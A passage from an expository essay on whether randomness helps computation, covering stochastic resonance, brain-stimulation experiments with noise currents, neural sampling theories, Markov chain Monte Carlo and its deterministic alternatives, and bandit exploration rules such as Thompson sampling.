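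Lawrence Ward and colleagues replied to Tougaard with models in which noise helped for other reasons. According to McDonnell and Abbott, Tougaard eventually accepted that noise can make up for the nonlinear way in which neurons produce spikes, but maintained that noise never makes the signal itself easier to detect. By then the two sides largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether a neuron's nonlinearity counts as a fault.

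### A hundred identical detectors

Nigel Stocks (2000) described a kind of stochastic resonance that is hard to dismiss with the threshold objection. Suppose 100 detectors all have a threshold of 0 and receive the same signal, which can be positive or negative. Without noise, they all fire when the signal is positive and none fires when it is negative, so together they give no more information than a single detector. If each detector has its own noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 69 of them fire when the signal is 0.5, about 84 when it is 1, and about 98 when it is 2. Counting the detectors that fire therefore gives a fair estimate of the signal's strength.

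This is called suprathreshold stochastic resonance because it works even when the signal is strong enough to cross the threshold. It requires each detector to have its own noise. *Array enhanced stochastic resonance and spatially correlated noises* explains that if the detectors share the same noise, they fire together and the array behaves like a single detector. In the paddlefish experiment, the electrodes applied the same random field to every receptor, so the added noise could not have helped in this way.

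Without noise, identical detectors together give at most one bit of information, a single yes-or-no answer, wherever their shared threshold is set. *Optimal stimulus and noise distributions for information transmission via suprathreshold stochastic resonance* (2007) shows how to match the noise to the signal so that a large array transmits as much information as possible. For N detectors, the maximum is about ½ log2(πN/(2e)) bits, where e is about 2.718, which gives 2.9 bits for 100 detectors.

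A sceptic can still reply that giving the detectors different thresholds works better than adding noise. Seven noise-free detectors whose thresholds divide the range of signals into eight equally likely parts transmit three bits, slightly more than 100 identical noisy detectors. A hundred noise-free detectors with different thresholds could transmit almost 6.7 bits.

If the noise is unavoidable, however, identical thresholds can be the best choice. *Point singularities and suprathreshold stochastic resonance in optimal coding* calculates the best thresholds for an array of 15 detectors at different noise levels. The best thresholds are spread out when the noise is weak, gather into groups as it gets stronger, and are all the same above a certain level. A brain made of very noisy neurons might therefore do well to give many of them the same threshold. Less noise would still be better if the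 thresholds could adapt to it, and McDonnell and Abbott accept that the benefit of noise disappears when the whole population is optimized.

### When precise tuning is hard

McDonnell and Abbott reply that real neurons could not plausibly achieve the optimal arrangement because it is extremely complex. A simpler arrangement that benefits from noise can come close to it over a wide range of conditions. They also argue that evolution had to work with noise it could not remove, and that detecting a signal is not always the goal.

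Noise can also protect a detector against a change in the signal. If the threshold is 0.4 and the signal weakens from 0.8 to 0.3, a noise-free detector's accuracy falls from perfect to chance. With noise of standard deviation 0.4, the detector would be right 62 per cent of the time with the weaker signal, but only 84 per cent of the time with the stronger one.

But regular variation can provide the same protection with less loss of accuracy. *Contrast detection is enhanced by deterministic, high-frequency transcranial alternating current stimulation* (Potok, van der Groen and colleagues, 2023) analyses a detector that receives a triangle wave instead of noise. If the threshold is 1 and the wave rises and falls steadily between 0 and 1, a signal of 0.8 keeps the total above the threshold 80 per cent of the time, and a signal of 0.5 does so 50 per cent of the time. Without a signal, the total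 never exceeds the threshold. The detector therefore measures the signal's strength exactly, with no false alarms, provided that the signal lasts for several cycles of the wave.

The remaining advantage of noise is that neurons already have it, whereas a brain would need some mechanism to generate a triangle wave or maintain a set of different thresholds. Nobody has shown that either would be particularly demanding for a brain, and neurons already differ from one another in their thresholds.

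Stochastic resonance therefore has no algorithmic advantage over a well-designed deterministic detector. It helps when a detector is badly adjusted or when many detectors are identical, which may matter if better parts are hard to make. A digital computer rarely needs this help, because once a sensor has recorded an input of 0.8, a program can compare it with any number or add it to other readings without first turning it into a yes or no. If the sensor itself has a coarse threshold, an engineer can add a regular wave or pseudorandom noise before the measurement.

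Whether brains depend on their own noise in this way is a separate question. McDonnell and Abbott say that the decisive experiment would remove an animal's natural noise and show that its abilities suffer for that reason alone. Deafness roughly approximates this experiment, because fibres in a healthy auditory nerve fire irregularly and deaf ears lack some sources of this irregularity. Researchers have therefore proposed adding noise to the signals from cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve directly. If this improved hearing, it would support a role for the ear's own noise, but not for true randomness, since the implant could use pseudorandom numbers.

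### Random and regular currents in the brain

Researchers can add noise directly to the cortex with transcranial random noise stimulation, which passes a weak, randomly varying current between electrodes on the scalp. Onno van der Groen and Nicole Wenderoth (2016) reported that a moderate current over the visual cortex helped people see faint patterns, but that a stronger one did not.

Potok, Post and colleagues (2023), in *Modulation of Visual Contrast Sensitivity with tRNS across the Visual System*, repeated the idea with 24 people. Participants looked for a faint striped patch in one of four parts of a screen, and the researchers measured the contrast at which they found it half the time. The best current, 0.75 milliamps, lowered this contrast by about 9 per cent on average. To avoid picking a lucky score, the researchers also chose each person's best current from one block of trials and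 tested it on the next. Measured this way, the benefit shrank to about 4 per cent and was only just significant.

Nineteen of these people came back for another session an average of five months later, and the current that had worked best for them no longer helped. Applying the current near the eyes to stimulate the retina did not reliably help either. Participants could often feel the current on their scalp, which might have made them more alert, but the benefit remained after the researchers statistically controlled for this.

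Ghin and colleagues had reported a larger effect on motion perception. Sixteen people watched moving dots on the left or right side of a screen and judged their overall direction. A noise current over the brain's left motion area, which mainly serves the right side of the screen, improved performance on that side by about 10.5 percentage points relative to the left.

Edwards, Ruhde and colleagues (2025), in *No facilitatory effects of transcranial random noise stimulation on motion processing*, tried to replicate this with 42 people after preregistering their methods and predictions. On average, people needed 71.9 per cent of the dots to move together on the right side and 70.7 per cent on the left, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted. A real current over the motion area also did no better than a sham treatment or a current over the forehead.

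Edwards and colleagues suggest that their current of 1.5 milliamps may have been too strong, but it was equal to the current Potok, Post and colleagues used. Edwards and colleagues measured theirs from the top of the wave to the bottom, while Potok, Post and colleagues measured from the middle to the top. Current strength therefore does not easily explain the failure, although the two experiments stimulated different areas and used different tasks. Edwards and colleagues also used larger electrodes than Ghin's team, and they could have missed an effect smaller than the one Ghin reported.

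Potok, van der Groen and colleagues also tested whether the current has to be random. During the striped-patch task, they gave 28 people a triangle wave and 28 a smooth sine wave, both repeating 80 times a second. Some people took part in both experiments. The most effective currents lowered the contrast people needed by 6 to 8 per cent.

They then compared these results with those of the earlier noise experiment. Averaged over all currents, the benefit was 0.17 standard deviations for the triangle wave, 0.24 for the sine wave and 0.25 for the noise. The data were about nine times as likely if the three worked equally well as if they differed.

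The comparison is imperfect because the noise data came from a separate group, all three effects were small, and regular currents could help through another mechanism, such as making neurons fire in time with them. But it comes close to a direct test of whether randomness matters, and the results show no sign that it does. Even the "random" current was pseudorandom, because the researchers generated it in the programming environment MATLAB. These experiments therefore don't support a source advantage.

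### From seeing to thinking

Detecting faint signals is a small part of general intelligence, so stochastic resonance would matter much more if it also improved decisions or reasoning. In principle it could, because neurons deep in the brain also have thresholds and receive weak signals from one another.

Some experiments have tested more than simple detection. In *Stochastic resonance enhances the rate of evidence accumulation during combined brain stimulation*, van der Groen, Tang and colleagues (2018) applied noise over the visual cortex while people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and concluded that the noise helped people gather evidence faster. The evidence was still a weak visual signal, so this may be the same sensory effect seen at a later stage.

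In *Modifying response times in the Simon task with transcranial random noise stimulation*, McIntosh and Mehring (2017) asked people to respond to the colour of an object and ignore its position. Noise made them respond faster, but by a similar amount whether the position agreed with the correct response or conflicted with it. It therefore did not specifically help people resist the distraction, which is the more cognitive part of the task.

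Other researchers have reported that noise currents improve arithmetic and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Edwards and colleagues mention these results, but also a reported improvement in recognizing faces that another team could not replicate. Even a reliable improvement might not be stochastic resonance, because the currents may simply make neurons more excitable by opening their sodium channels. To show that the randomness mattered, researchers would have to compare noise currents with regular ones, as in the experiment with faint stripes.

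Clinical results are also mixed. *tRNS boosts visual perceptual learning in participants with bilateral macular degeneration* reports that, in people with this disease of central vision, training combined with noise improved the detection of faint patterns more than training alone. But only the group without noise got better at recognizing objects crowded together. A 2026 review, *Non-invasive neuroregulation techniques applied to patients with consciousness disorders*, describes a trial of noise applied over the prefrontal cortex in nine patients who were awake but showed no signs of awareness. One progressed to a minimally conscious state, but the group did not improve significantly more than with a sham treatment.

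## Thinking by drawing samples

People rarely have enough evidence to be certain about what they see, hear or plan to do, so much of thinking consists of judging how probable different explanations are. Calculating these probabilities exactly can take enormous computation, and drawing random samples is a standard way to approximate them. If brains also do this, noise would help with perception and judgment in general, not only with detecting faint signals.

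### Why exact inference is expensive

Suppose a lawn is wet in the morning. It rains on one night in five, a sprinkler runs on one night in five whether or not it rains, and nothing else wets the grass. Out of 25 typical nights, 16 have neither rain nor the sprinkler, four have only rain, four have only the sprinkler and one has both. The lawn is wet after nine of these nights, and it rained on five of the nine, so the probability of rain is 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

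The 20 per cent chance of rain before anyone looks at the lawn is the prior probability. The posterior distribution gives the probability of each explanation given the evidence. Here it is 4/9 for rain only, 4/9 for the sprinkler only and 1/9 for both. To find it, we multiply each explanation's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true. We then divide each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

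Exact inference takes so much computation because the total covers every possible explanation. Two yes-or-no causes have four combinations, 30 have about a billion, and 100 have about 10^30. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) point out in *One and Done?* that even small problems can have a huge number of explanations. Six variables can cause one another in more than 3 million ways, and there are over 100,000 ways to sort ten objects into groups.

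Some problems have a structure that allows a deterministic shortcut. If 100 yes-or-no variables form a line and each directly affects only the next, a program can work along the line, keeping a running summary, with only a few hundred multiplications. In *Neural Dynamics as Sampling*, Buesing, Bill and colleagues (2011) describe a family of such methods, which reorder the sums and products to avoid repeated work. Most of this saving disappears when many variables affect one another in loops.

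Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no polynomial-time algorithm, even one that uses random bits, can reliably approximate posterior probabilities in every problem unless such algorithms can also solve k-SAT and other equally hard problems. Sampling is still useful because many problems are easier than the worst ones.

### A chain of guesses

The simplest way to sample for the lawn example is to imagine nights at random, discard those that leave the lawn dry, and count how often it rained on the rest. This keeps nine of every 25 nights. But if the evidence is a detailed image with a prior probability of one in a billion, the method discards about a billion imagined scenes for each one it keeps.

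Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids this waste by starting from an explanation that fits the evidence and repeatedly making small random changes to it. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the present state and chance. One version, Gibbs sampling, redraws one variable at a time while holding the others fixed. In the lawn example, if the sprinkler did not run, it must have rained. If the sprinkler did run, that already accounts for the wet lawn, so the probability of rain is 1/5 again. The sprinkler is redrawn in the same way, with the two causes swapped.

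Here are six steps of the chain. At each step, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the answer is yes if the number is below the probability.

| Step | Variable | Probability of yes | Random number | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | Rain only |
| 1 | Rain | 1 | 0.42 | Rain only |
| 2 | Sprinkler | 1/5 | 0.13 | Both |
| 3 | Rain | 1/5 | 0.64 | Sprinkler only |
| 4 | Sprinkler | 1 | 0.90 | Sprinkler only |
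| 5 | Rain | 1/5 | 0.07 | Both |
| 6 | Sprinkler | 1/5 | 0.81 | Rain only |

Two steps make a round. Over many rounds, 4/9 end with rain only, 4/9 with the sprinkler only and 1/9 with both, which is the posterior distribution. Buesing and colleagues cite the theorem that the chain's long-run probabilities do not depend on where it started, provided it can get from any state to any other and cannot become trapped in a fixed cycle. The program never has to list all the combinations of causes. With 100 causes, a round takes 100 small steps.

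The random numbers are essential to this method. If the program always chose the more probable answer instead, it would start with rain and the sprinkler off, keep the rain because the sprinkler was off, and keep the sprinkler off because it had rained. It would repeat this forever and conclude that rain was certain.

Even with random numbers, a chain can be slow. If rain and the sprinkler each occurred on only one night in a thousand, the chain would keep one explanation for about a thousand rounds before switching to the other. A short run would make one explanation look nearly certain, although the two are equally probable.

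### How accuracy grows with the number of samples

The average of N independent samples has a typical error of σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of a single sample. The variances of independent samples add, so the typical error of their sum is σ√N, and dividing by N to get the average reduces this to σ/√N.

For the probability of rain, σ is about 0.5. An estimate from 100 independent samples is typically off by about 5 percentage points, and one from 10,000 by half a point, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many samples. Samples from a chain each give less information because each resembles the one before. In the lawn example, about 4.6 rounds give as much information as one independent sample.

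The formula for sampling error does not include the number of variables, so a hundred independent samples estimate the probability of rain equally well whether the model has two causes or a million. Drawing each sample does take longer in the larger model. Rare events need more samples, because a hundred will miss an event with a probability of one in a thousand about nine times out of ten.

### The neural sampling hypothesis

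Patrik Hoyer and Aapo Hyvärinen suggested in 2003 that neural variability is a form of Monte Carlo sampling. Fiser, Berkes and colleagues (2010), in *Statistically optimal perception and learning*, developed the idea into a broader theory of how the cortex represents uncertainty. The hypothesis is that the pattern of activity across a group of neurons at one moment represents one possible interpretation of the evidence, such as a particular set of edges in a scene. The activity then moves through other interpretations, spending more time on the more probable ones. Responses should therefore vary more when the evidence is ambiguous.

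The hypothesis also gives a role to spontaneous activity, which continues without a stimulus. With no evidence, the posterior is the same as the prior, so this activity should consist of samples of what the brain expects to encounter. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* adds that this could speed up reactions, because the network would already be close to the states that likely inputs produce.

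Buesing and colleagues showed how a network of spiking neurons could draw the samples. Each neuron represents one yes-or-no variable, and a spike sets the variable to yes for a fixed short time. Given the current state of the other neurons, the neuron's voltage must equal the log-odds of yes, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no. For a large class of distributions, a neuron can compute this voltage as a weighted sum of its inputs, as simple model neurons do. It then fires at random with a probability that depends on the voltage. Ignoring the neuron's recovery time, log-odds of 2 correspond to an 88 per cent chance of yes, 0 to 50 per cent, and −2 to 12 per cent.

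Ordinary Gibbs sampling does not suit spiking neurons, because it can switch a variable off at any step, while a spike's effects last for a fixed time. Buesing and colleagues gave each neuron a countdown that starts at each spike, and proved that the network still samples from the right distribution. Holding the neurons for the observed variables on or off makes the rest of the network sample from the posterior.

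Pecevski, Buesing and Maass (2011), in *Probabilistic Inference in General Graphical Models through Sampling*, extended this to problems in which one cause makes another less likely, as the sprinkler does with rain. They called variability between trials a necessary ingredient of such a system. Maass (2014) argued more broadly that noise should count as a resource for networks of spiking neurons. *The high-conductance state enables neural sampling in networks of LIF neurons* (2016) lists practical advantages of the method. The network has a rough answer at any time and improves it with more time. To find the probability of one variable, other neurons need only that variable's samples.

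Sampling takes time, which is a problem if the world changes quickly. *Ensembles of Spiking Neurons with Noise Support Optimal Probabilistic Inference* (Legenstein and Maass, 2014) addresses this by using a group of neurons for each variable, so the network draws many samples at once.

### Tests in ferrets and monkeys

If spontaneous activity consists of samples from the prior, each pattern should occur as often in spontaneous activity as it does, on average, in responses to natural scenes. This is because averaging the posterior over everything an animal usually sees gives back the prior, if the animal's model of the world is accurate.

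Berkes, Orbán and colleagues (2009) tested this prediction in *Matching spontaneous and evoked activity in V1*, using 14 awake ferrets aged 29 to 151 days. They recorded from the primary visual cortex with 16 electrodes while the animals watched a film and while they sat in darkness. In each two-millisecond window, they noted which electrodes picked up a spike, which gives 65,536 possible patterns. They then compared how often each pattern occurred in the two conditions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how many extra bits it takes to record the patterns from one condition with a code designed for the other.

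Berkes and colleagues (2011), in *Spontaneous cortical activity reveals hallmarks of an optimal internal model*, found that ferrets' brain activity in the dark resembled their activity while watching natural scenes. In ferrets with mature vision, a code designed for one kind of activity would need less than 1.5 per cent more bits than the minimum to describe the other. The match improved with age, and it depended on which electrodes were active together as well as on how active each one was. Activity evoked by artificial patterns on a screen was less like the activity in the dark.

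These results fit the hypothesis, but the match could have other causes. Recordings from anaesthetized rats and cats suggest that the frequencies of such patterns depend mostly on rises and falls in overall activity, which could be similar in light and darkness for other reasons. A network that strengthens connections between neurons that are often active together might also reproduce familiar patterns without representing any probabilities. The trend may not be universal either, since *Spontaneous and evoked activity patterns diverge over development* (Avitan, Pujic and Mölter) reported the opposite in young zebrafish.

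Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016) made more detailed predictions in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*. In their model, an image is a sum of simple features, such as edges at different angles, multiplied by an overall contrast. The neurons' voltages are samples of how strongly each feature is present. The researchers set most of the model's parameters from the statistics of natural images and tuned only three to neural data.

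A faint image leaves much more doubt about its features than a clear one, so the model predicts that responses will vary less as contrast rises. Rotating a striped pattern does not make it less clear, so its angle should hardly affect the variability. Data from awake macaques fitted both predictions. Among conditions with matching average responses, the Fano factor, which is the variance of the spike count divided by its mean, fell as contrast rose but stayed about the same at different angles. The model also reproduced an effect seen in cats, whose neural responses to a film become more reliable when they see it through a larger window.

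Sampling in the model is slow because voltages in the visual cortex take about 20 milliseconds to become effectively independent of their earlier values. A neuron could therefore supply about ten independent samples in a fifth of a second, enough by the error law to estimate a probability near one half to within about 16 percentage points. Orbán and colleagues note that the brain could get more samples in the same time if many neurons represented the same feature.

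Later work has found more evidence linking variability to uncertainty, but not always evidence for sampling. *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics* (Festa, Aschner and colleagues, 2021) argues from images and macaque recordings that the variability reflects the statistics of natural scenes, as the hypothesis requires. However, Hennequin and colleagues explain patterns of variability by the dynamics of a stable circuit, which do not have to represent probabilities. *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* (Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues, 2020) found that the gain of macaque neurons, which scales their responses up or down, varies more when a stimulus is uncertain. In its model, the amount of this variation represents the uncertainty, and individual responses are not samples of possible interpretations.

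### Representing probabilities without samples

The main rival to neural sampling is the probabilistic population code, which Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck and colleagues proposed in 2006. In this theory, the firing rates of a whole population of neurons describe an entire probability distribution at once. Each neuron has a preferred value, such as a particular width of an object, and each of its spikes makes values near that value more probable. More spikes give a narrower, more certain distribution.

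Combining two sources of evidence is easy in such a code. Suppose seeing an object produces 40 spikes in one population and touching it produces 10 in another. If the two populations have matching preferences, a third can add the spikes together. Its estimate will lie four fifths of the way from the width suggested by touch to the width suggested by sight, which is the correct weighting. Ignoring an irrelevant variable is harder because neurons must multiply and divide their inputs, whereas with samples it requires no computation.

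*How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (Haefner, Savin and colleagues, 2024), a review that supporters of competing theories wrote together, concludes that there is no consensus about which code the brain uses. The theories are also harder to separate than they first seemed. For example, averaging a sampling network's activity over time can produce a different code, in which firing rates represent averages of the distribution.

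Orbán and colleagues argue that variability is the best way to tell the codes apart. In the simplest population codes, the variance of the spike count stays proportional to its mean. In a sampling code, the variance can change independently of the mean, as it did in the macaques when contrast changed. That result counts against the simplest population codes, but not against a code like Hénaff's, in which uncertainty controls the variability of gain.

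The two kinds of theory also differ on what the early visual areas represent. In population codes, these areas usually represent the likelihood, which depends only on the present image, and the prior is left to later areas. Sampling theories usually have them represent the posterior, so the same image should produce different activity when the animal's expectations change. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025) reports that the expectations mice form from their previous choices affect activity throughout the brain, including the primary visual cortex. A posterior code predicts this, but the signal might also reflect attention, and a population code could represent a posterior without sampling.

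Kuo and Walker (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes*, note that no experiment has yet targeted this difference directly. They trained one set of neural networks to read a likelihood from recorded activity and another to read a posterior. The two worked equally well on 169 existing recording sessions. Their theory predicts this, because every stimulus angle was equally likely in these experiments, so the likelihood and the posterior have the same shape.

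In one proposed experiment, animals are trained in two contexts, each with its own typical range of angles, and their responses to the same image are then compared. If the ranges are too similar, the animals' expectations will barely change between contexts, and if they are too different, few images will be plausible in both. For faint images, the comparison should work best, by calculation, with ranges centred about 30 degrees apart, each with a standard deviation of about 20 degrees. A posterior code would still be harder to identify than a likelihood code, because its effect on the comparison is up to ten times smaller.

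### Deciding from one or two samples

People's judgments are often right on average but vary as samples would. Vul and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified new ones. The proportion of people who chose each category closely matched the probabilities from an ideal Bayesian model, but individuals did not answer like the model. Each seemed to have picked one or a few possible rules, with more probable rules picked more often, and applied them to every object.

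People also do this when they use everyday knowledge. When people are asked how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes, their answers are spread out much like real baking times. If one person guesses an unfamiliar quantity twice, the errors in the two guesses are partly independent, as they would be if each guess were a new sample.

Michael Mozer and colleagues objected in 2008 that a person who uses only two samples is not doing anything like Bayesian inference. Statisticians often use hundreds or thousands of samples. Vul and colleagues replied that people usually need to choose an action, not estimate a probability accurately, and that one sample may be enough to make that choice.

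In their analysis, a person picks whichever of two options most samples favour. Suppose the better option's chance of being right is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 100 per cent. Someone who knew the exact chances would then be right 75 per cent of the time. The table applies this to a person who spends an hour making such choices, taking one second per sample and five seconds to act.

| Samples per choice | Choices in an hour | Right choices | Right minus wrong |
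|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 600 | 67% | 200 |
| 3 | 450 | 70% | 180 |
| 5 | 360 | 71% | 154 |
| 101 | 34 | 75% | 17 |

One sample provides most of the possible accuracy, and extra samples add too little to justify the time they take. Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best when acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample and a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains. This result assumes many small decisions. For a single high-stakes decision, such as whether to have an operation, it is worth taking much longer.

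The analysis also assumes that people can draw samples from the right posterior. A Markov chain that starts from a poor guess may need many steps to reach even one good sample. Falk Lieder and colleagues (2018) used this to explain anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to a number they have just considered. In their theory, people start from that number, adjust it step by step as the chain would, and stop early because each step takes time.

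For example, suppose someone's first guess is 60 too high and each step removes a fifth of the remaining error on average. After five steps the guess is still about 20 too high, and after ten it is about 6 too high. Later steps take as long as early ones but improve the guess less, so it can be sensible to stop while some bias remains. In experiments, people adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was higher, and more when the penalty for errors was higher, as the theory predicts. But a deterministic process that adjusted the guess in steps would behave the same way on average, so the results do not show that people use random samples.

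Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater (2020) proposed that people judge probabilities by counting samples and adjust for having only a few. In a simple version, people add one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" to the count before dividing. If an event happens in nine of ten samples, they estimate its probability as 10/12, or 83 per cent, instead of 90. This adjustment would explain why people avoid extreme probabilities.

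The model can also explain why people sometimes judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Suppose an event has a true probability of 10 per cent, and the event combined with a second condition has a true probability of 9 per cent. If people draw 20 samples for the event, their average estimate is 14 per cent. If the combination is harder to imagine and they draw only five samples for it, their average estimate is 21 per cent.

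Fintan Costello and Paul Watts had already explained many of the same judgments by assuming that people sometimes misread their own memories. If people misread one memory in 12, they would also estimate, on average, that an event that happened 90 per cent of the time had a probability of 83 per cent. Researchers therefore cannot always use average judgments to distinguish a model with random samples from a model with simple errors, and have to look at how the judgments vary.

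Johan Kwisthout and colleagues (2011) raised a deeper objection, that even approximate Bayesian inference takes too much computation in general, whatever method people use. A complete theory would have to explain which problems people can solve quickly by sampling, and why everyday problems are among them.

### Replacing the random samples

A computer that imitated a sampling brain would normally use pseudorandom numbers. The 1/√N law also applies to them, unless the generator has a flaw that affects the task, as R250 did in the magnet simulations.

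Other methods replace the random draws with something more orderly, and on the lawn example their results range from good to bad. The table gives each method's estimate of the probability of rain, which should be 55.6 per cent. Every method except the last uses a chain, which was run for 900 rounds.

| Method | Estimated probability of rain |
|---|---|
| Random or pseudorandom numbers | 55.6%, give or take about 3.5 points |
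| Evenly spaced numbers, used in order | 0.2% |
| Herding | 55.6% |
| Variational approximation | 100% or 20%, depending on where it starts |

Evenly spaced points work very well on simpler tasks. If we estimate the average of x² between 0 and 1, which is 1/3, by calculating x² at 100 random points, the typical error is about 0.03. With 100 evenly spaced points, the error is less than 0.00001. Methods of this kind, called quasi-Monte Carlo, can have an error close to 1/N with N points, instead of the 1/√N of random sampling.

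Deterministic sets of points lose their guarantee when there are many variables. A grid with ten points in each direction has 100 points in two dimensions and 10^100 in a hundred. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods arrange the points better, but the usual bound on their error includes a factor of (log N)^d for N points in d dimensions, so in a hundred dimensions it is useless at any practical number of points. They can still do better than the bound suggests. Spassimir Paskov and Joseph Traub (1995) found that quasi-Monte Carlo beat random sampling at pricing a financial product with 360 variables, apparently because only a few combinations of the variables matter much.

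The lawn estimate of 0.2 per cent has a different cause. A standard evenly spaced sequence begins 0.5, 0.25, 0.75, 0.125, 0.625, 0.375, 0.875, and every second number, starting with the first, is at least 0.5. The chain uses these numbers to decide whether it rained. When its current state has the sprinkler on, it chooses rain only if the number is below 0.2, so from the third round onwards it is stuck with the sprinkler. In 2005, Art Owen and Seth Tribble proved that more carefully constructed sequences work in such chains.

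Herding, which Max Welling introduced in 2009, chooses each sample to correct the imbalance in the samples so far. For the lawn, the program keeps one counter for choosing whether it rained when the sprinkler has run, and another for choosing whether the sprinkler ran when it has rained. Each time it makes one of these choices, it adds 1/5 to that counter. It chooses yes only when the counter reaches 1, then resets it to zero. Starting from rain only, the chain repeats a cycle of nine rounds, with four of rain only, one of both and four of the sprinkler only. These proportions match the posterior exactly, and the program uses no random numbers.

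Luke Bornn and colleagues proved in 2013 that the error of this kind of chain shrinks as 1/N if every variable directly affects every other. They left open whether the chain always converges to the right answer when each variable affects only some of the others. The chain also needs a counter for each combination of values of the variables that affect a choice. A neuron with 20 yes-or-no inputs would need about a million counters, and a real neuron has thousands of inputs. A random number replaces all these counters, so here randomness saves memory, as it did for the machine with two memory states. A pseudorandom generator saves nearly all of that memory too, since every neuron in a simulation can share one.

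Variational approximation chooses a simpler type of distribution and adjusts it until it is as close as possible to the posterior. The simplest version treats all the variables as independent. But rain and the sprinkler are not independent once the lawn is known to be wet, because at least one of them must have wet it. The usual measure of closeness doesn't allow any probability on a night with neither, so the method has to make one cause certain and leave the other at 20 per cent. More computing time will not help, because no distribution of the chosen type matches the posterior.

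Haefner and colleagues make the same criticism of the free energy principle, a well-known theory of the brain, in the version that treats each variable as independent. Variational methods can allow for some dependence between variables and are often much faster than sampling when the dependence is weak. But sampling can get as close to the right answer as anyone likes, given enough time.

A system can also do most of the calculation in advance, during training. A neural network can then take a picture and give a 70 per cent probability that it shows a dog, in a single pass and with no random numbers. Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma (2017) argued that ordinary networks can learn to take uncertainty into account just by being trained on a task. But such a network can answer only the kinds of question it was trained on, whereas samples from a full model of a scene can be used to answer any question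 about it.

Random sampling therefore has an algorithmic advantage mainly when a problem has many interdependent variables and no structure that a deterministic method can exploit. Pseudorandom numbers also provide this advantage, but the algorithm must generate one for each random choice.

### Sampling with deterministic neurons

A brain that samples may not need noisy neurons either. *Stochastic inference with spiking neurons in the high-conductance state* (2016) builds on the finding that single neurons are largely deterministic. In its simulations, each neuron follows fixed rules but constantly receives irregular spikes from elsewhere. These spikes make its firing random enough for the network to sample from the intended distribution quite accurately.

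In a brain, the irregular spikes would probably come from other neurons doing other work. But neighbouring neurons receive many of the same spikes, so they vary together and the network samples from the wrong distribution. Dominik Dold and colleagues (2019) showed that learning can adjust the connections to compensate. They simulated several deterministic networks that used one another's spikes in place of noise, and the networks learned to perform Bayesian inference with no random source.

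## Random variation in learning and choice

In learning by trial and error, the evidence depends on what the learner tries, whereas someone who interprets a scene by drawing samples already has the evidence. A learner that always repeats its best method so far may never find a better one, and random variation is an obvious way to make it try something else.

### The bandit problem

Mathematicians study this difficulty through the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines, each of which pays out with a fixed but unknown probability, and plays one at a time. The gambler exploits by playing the machine that has paid best so far and explores by playing another. Regret is the expected shortfall in the gambler's winnings compared with playing the best machine every time.

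Suppose two slot machines pay out on 60 and 50 per cent of plays. Each play on the worse machine yields a tenth of a win less on average. A gambler who tosses a coin to choose between them can expect about 50,000 fewer wins in a million plays than one who always plays the better machine. A gambler who plays the machine with the better record so far, but chooses at random on every tenth play, can still expect at least 5,000 fewer, because the random choices never stop.

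An upper-confidence-bound rule explores without any random choices. It scores each machine by its success rate so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and plays the machine with the highest score. In UCB1, the best-known version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of plays and n is the number on that machine. The bonus shrinks when the gambler plays a machine and slowly grows when they play others, so they eventually return to every machine.

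Thompson sampling, a random rule that William Thompson proposed in 1933, keeps a probability distribution for each machine's payout rate, draws one sample from each distribution, and plays the machine with the highest sample. Say machine A has paid out on 60 of 100 plays and machine B on 5 of 10. UCB1 scores them 0.91 and 1.47, so it always plays B next. Thompson sampling plays B about 25 per cent of the time, if all payout rates were treated as equally likely at the start. Vul and colleagues proposed that people decide from a single sample in much the same way. In Thompson sampling, the variation between samples also makes the learner explore.

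In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that if a rule does well on every problem of this kind, its regret must grow at least in proportion to ln T, where T is the number of plays. For two machines that pay out 60 and 50 per cent of the time, the minimum is about 4.9 × ln T, or about 68 lost wins in a million plays and 135 in a trillion.

*Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) gave the first proof that Thompson sampling has logarithmic regret. *Thompson Sampling* (Kaufmann and colleagues, 2012) proved that the method reaches Lai and Robbins's minimum when payouts are all-or-nothing. UCB1 also has logarithmic regret, but its bonus is larger than necessary, and it would play the worse machine roughly 2,500 times in a million, for a regret of about 250. KL-UCB, a deterministic rule with a more exact bonus, also reaches the minimum,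 so Thompson sampling's advantage over UCB1 does not come from being random.

With enough knowledge, the best policy is deterministic, as the averaging argument implies. John Gittins proved in the 1970s that a gambler who knows the initial probability of each payout rate, and discounts future wins at a constant rate, can play optimally by calculating an index for each machine and always choosing the machine with the highest. But the index works only if playing one machine reveals nothing about the others. Thompson sampling is much easier to extend to problems with related options, such as choosing among thousands of similar advertisements.

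### Late results, many learners and opponents

A deterministic rule makes the same choice until its inputs change. Suppose machines A and B are versions of a web page, and 1,000 visitors arrive before any new results do. UCB1, in its simplest form, shows all of them B, while Thompson sampling shows B to about 250. If B succeeds 30 per cent of the time and A 60 per cent, UCB1 loses about 300 successes compared with showing everyone A, and Thompson sampling loses about 75.

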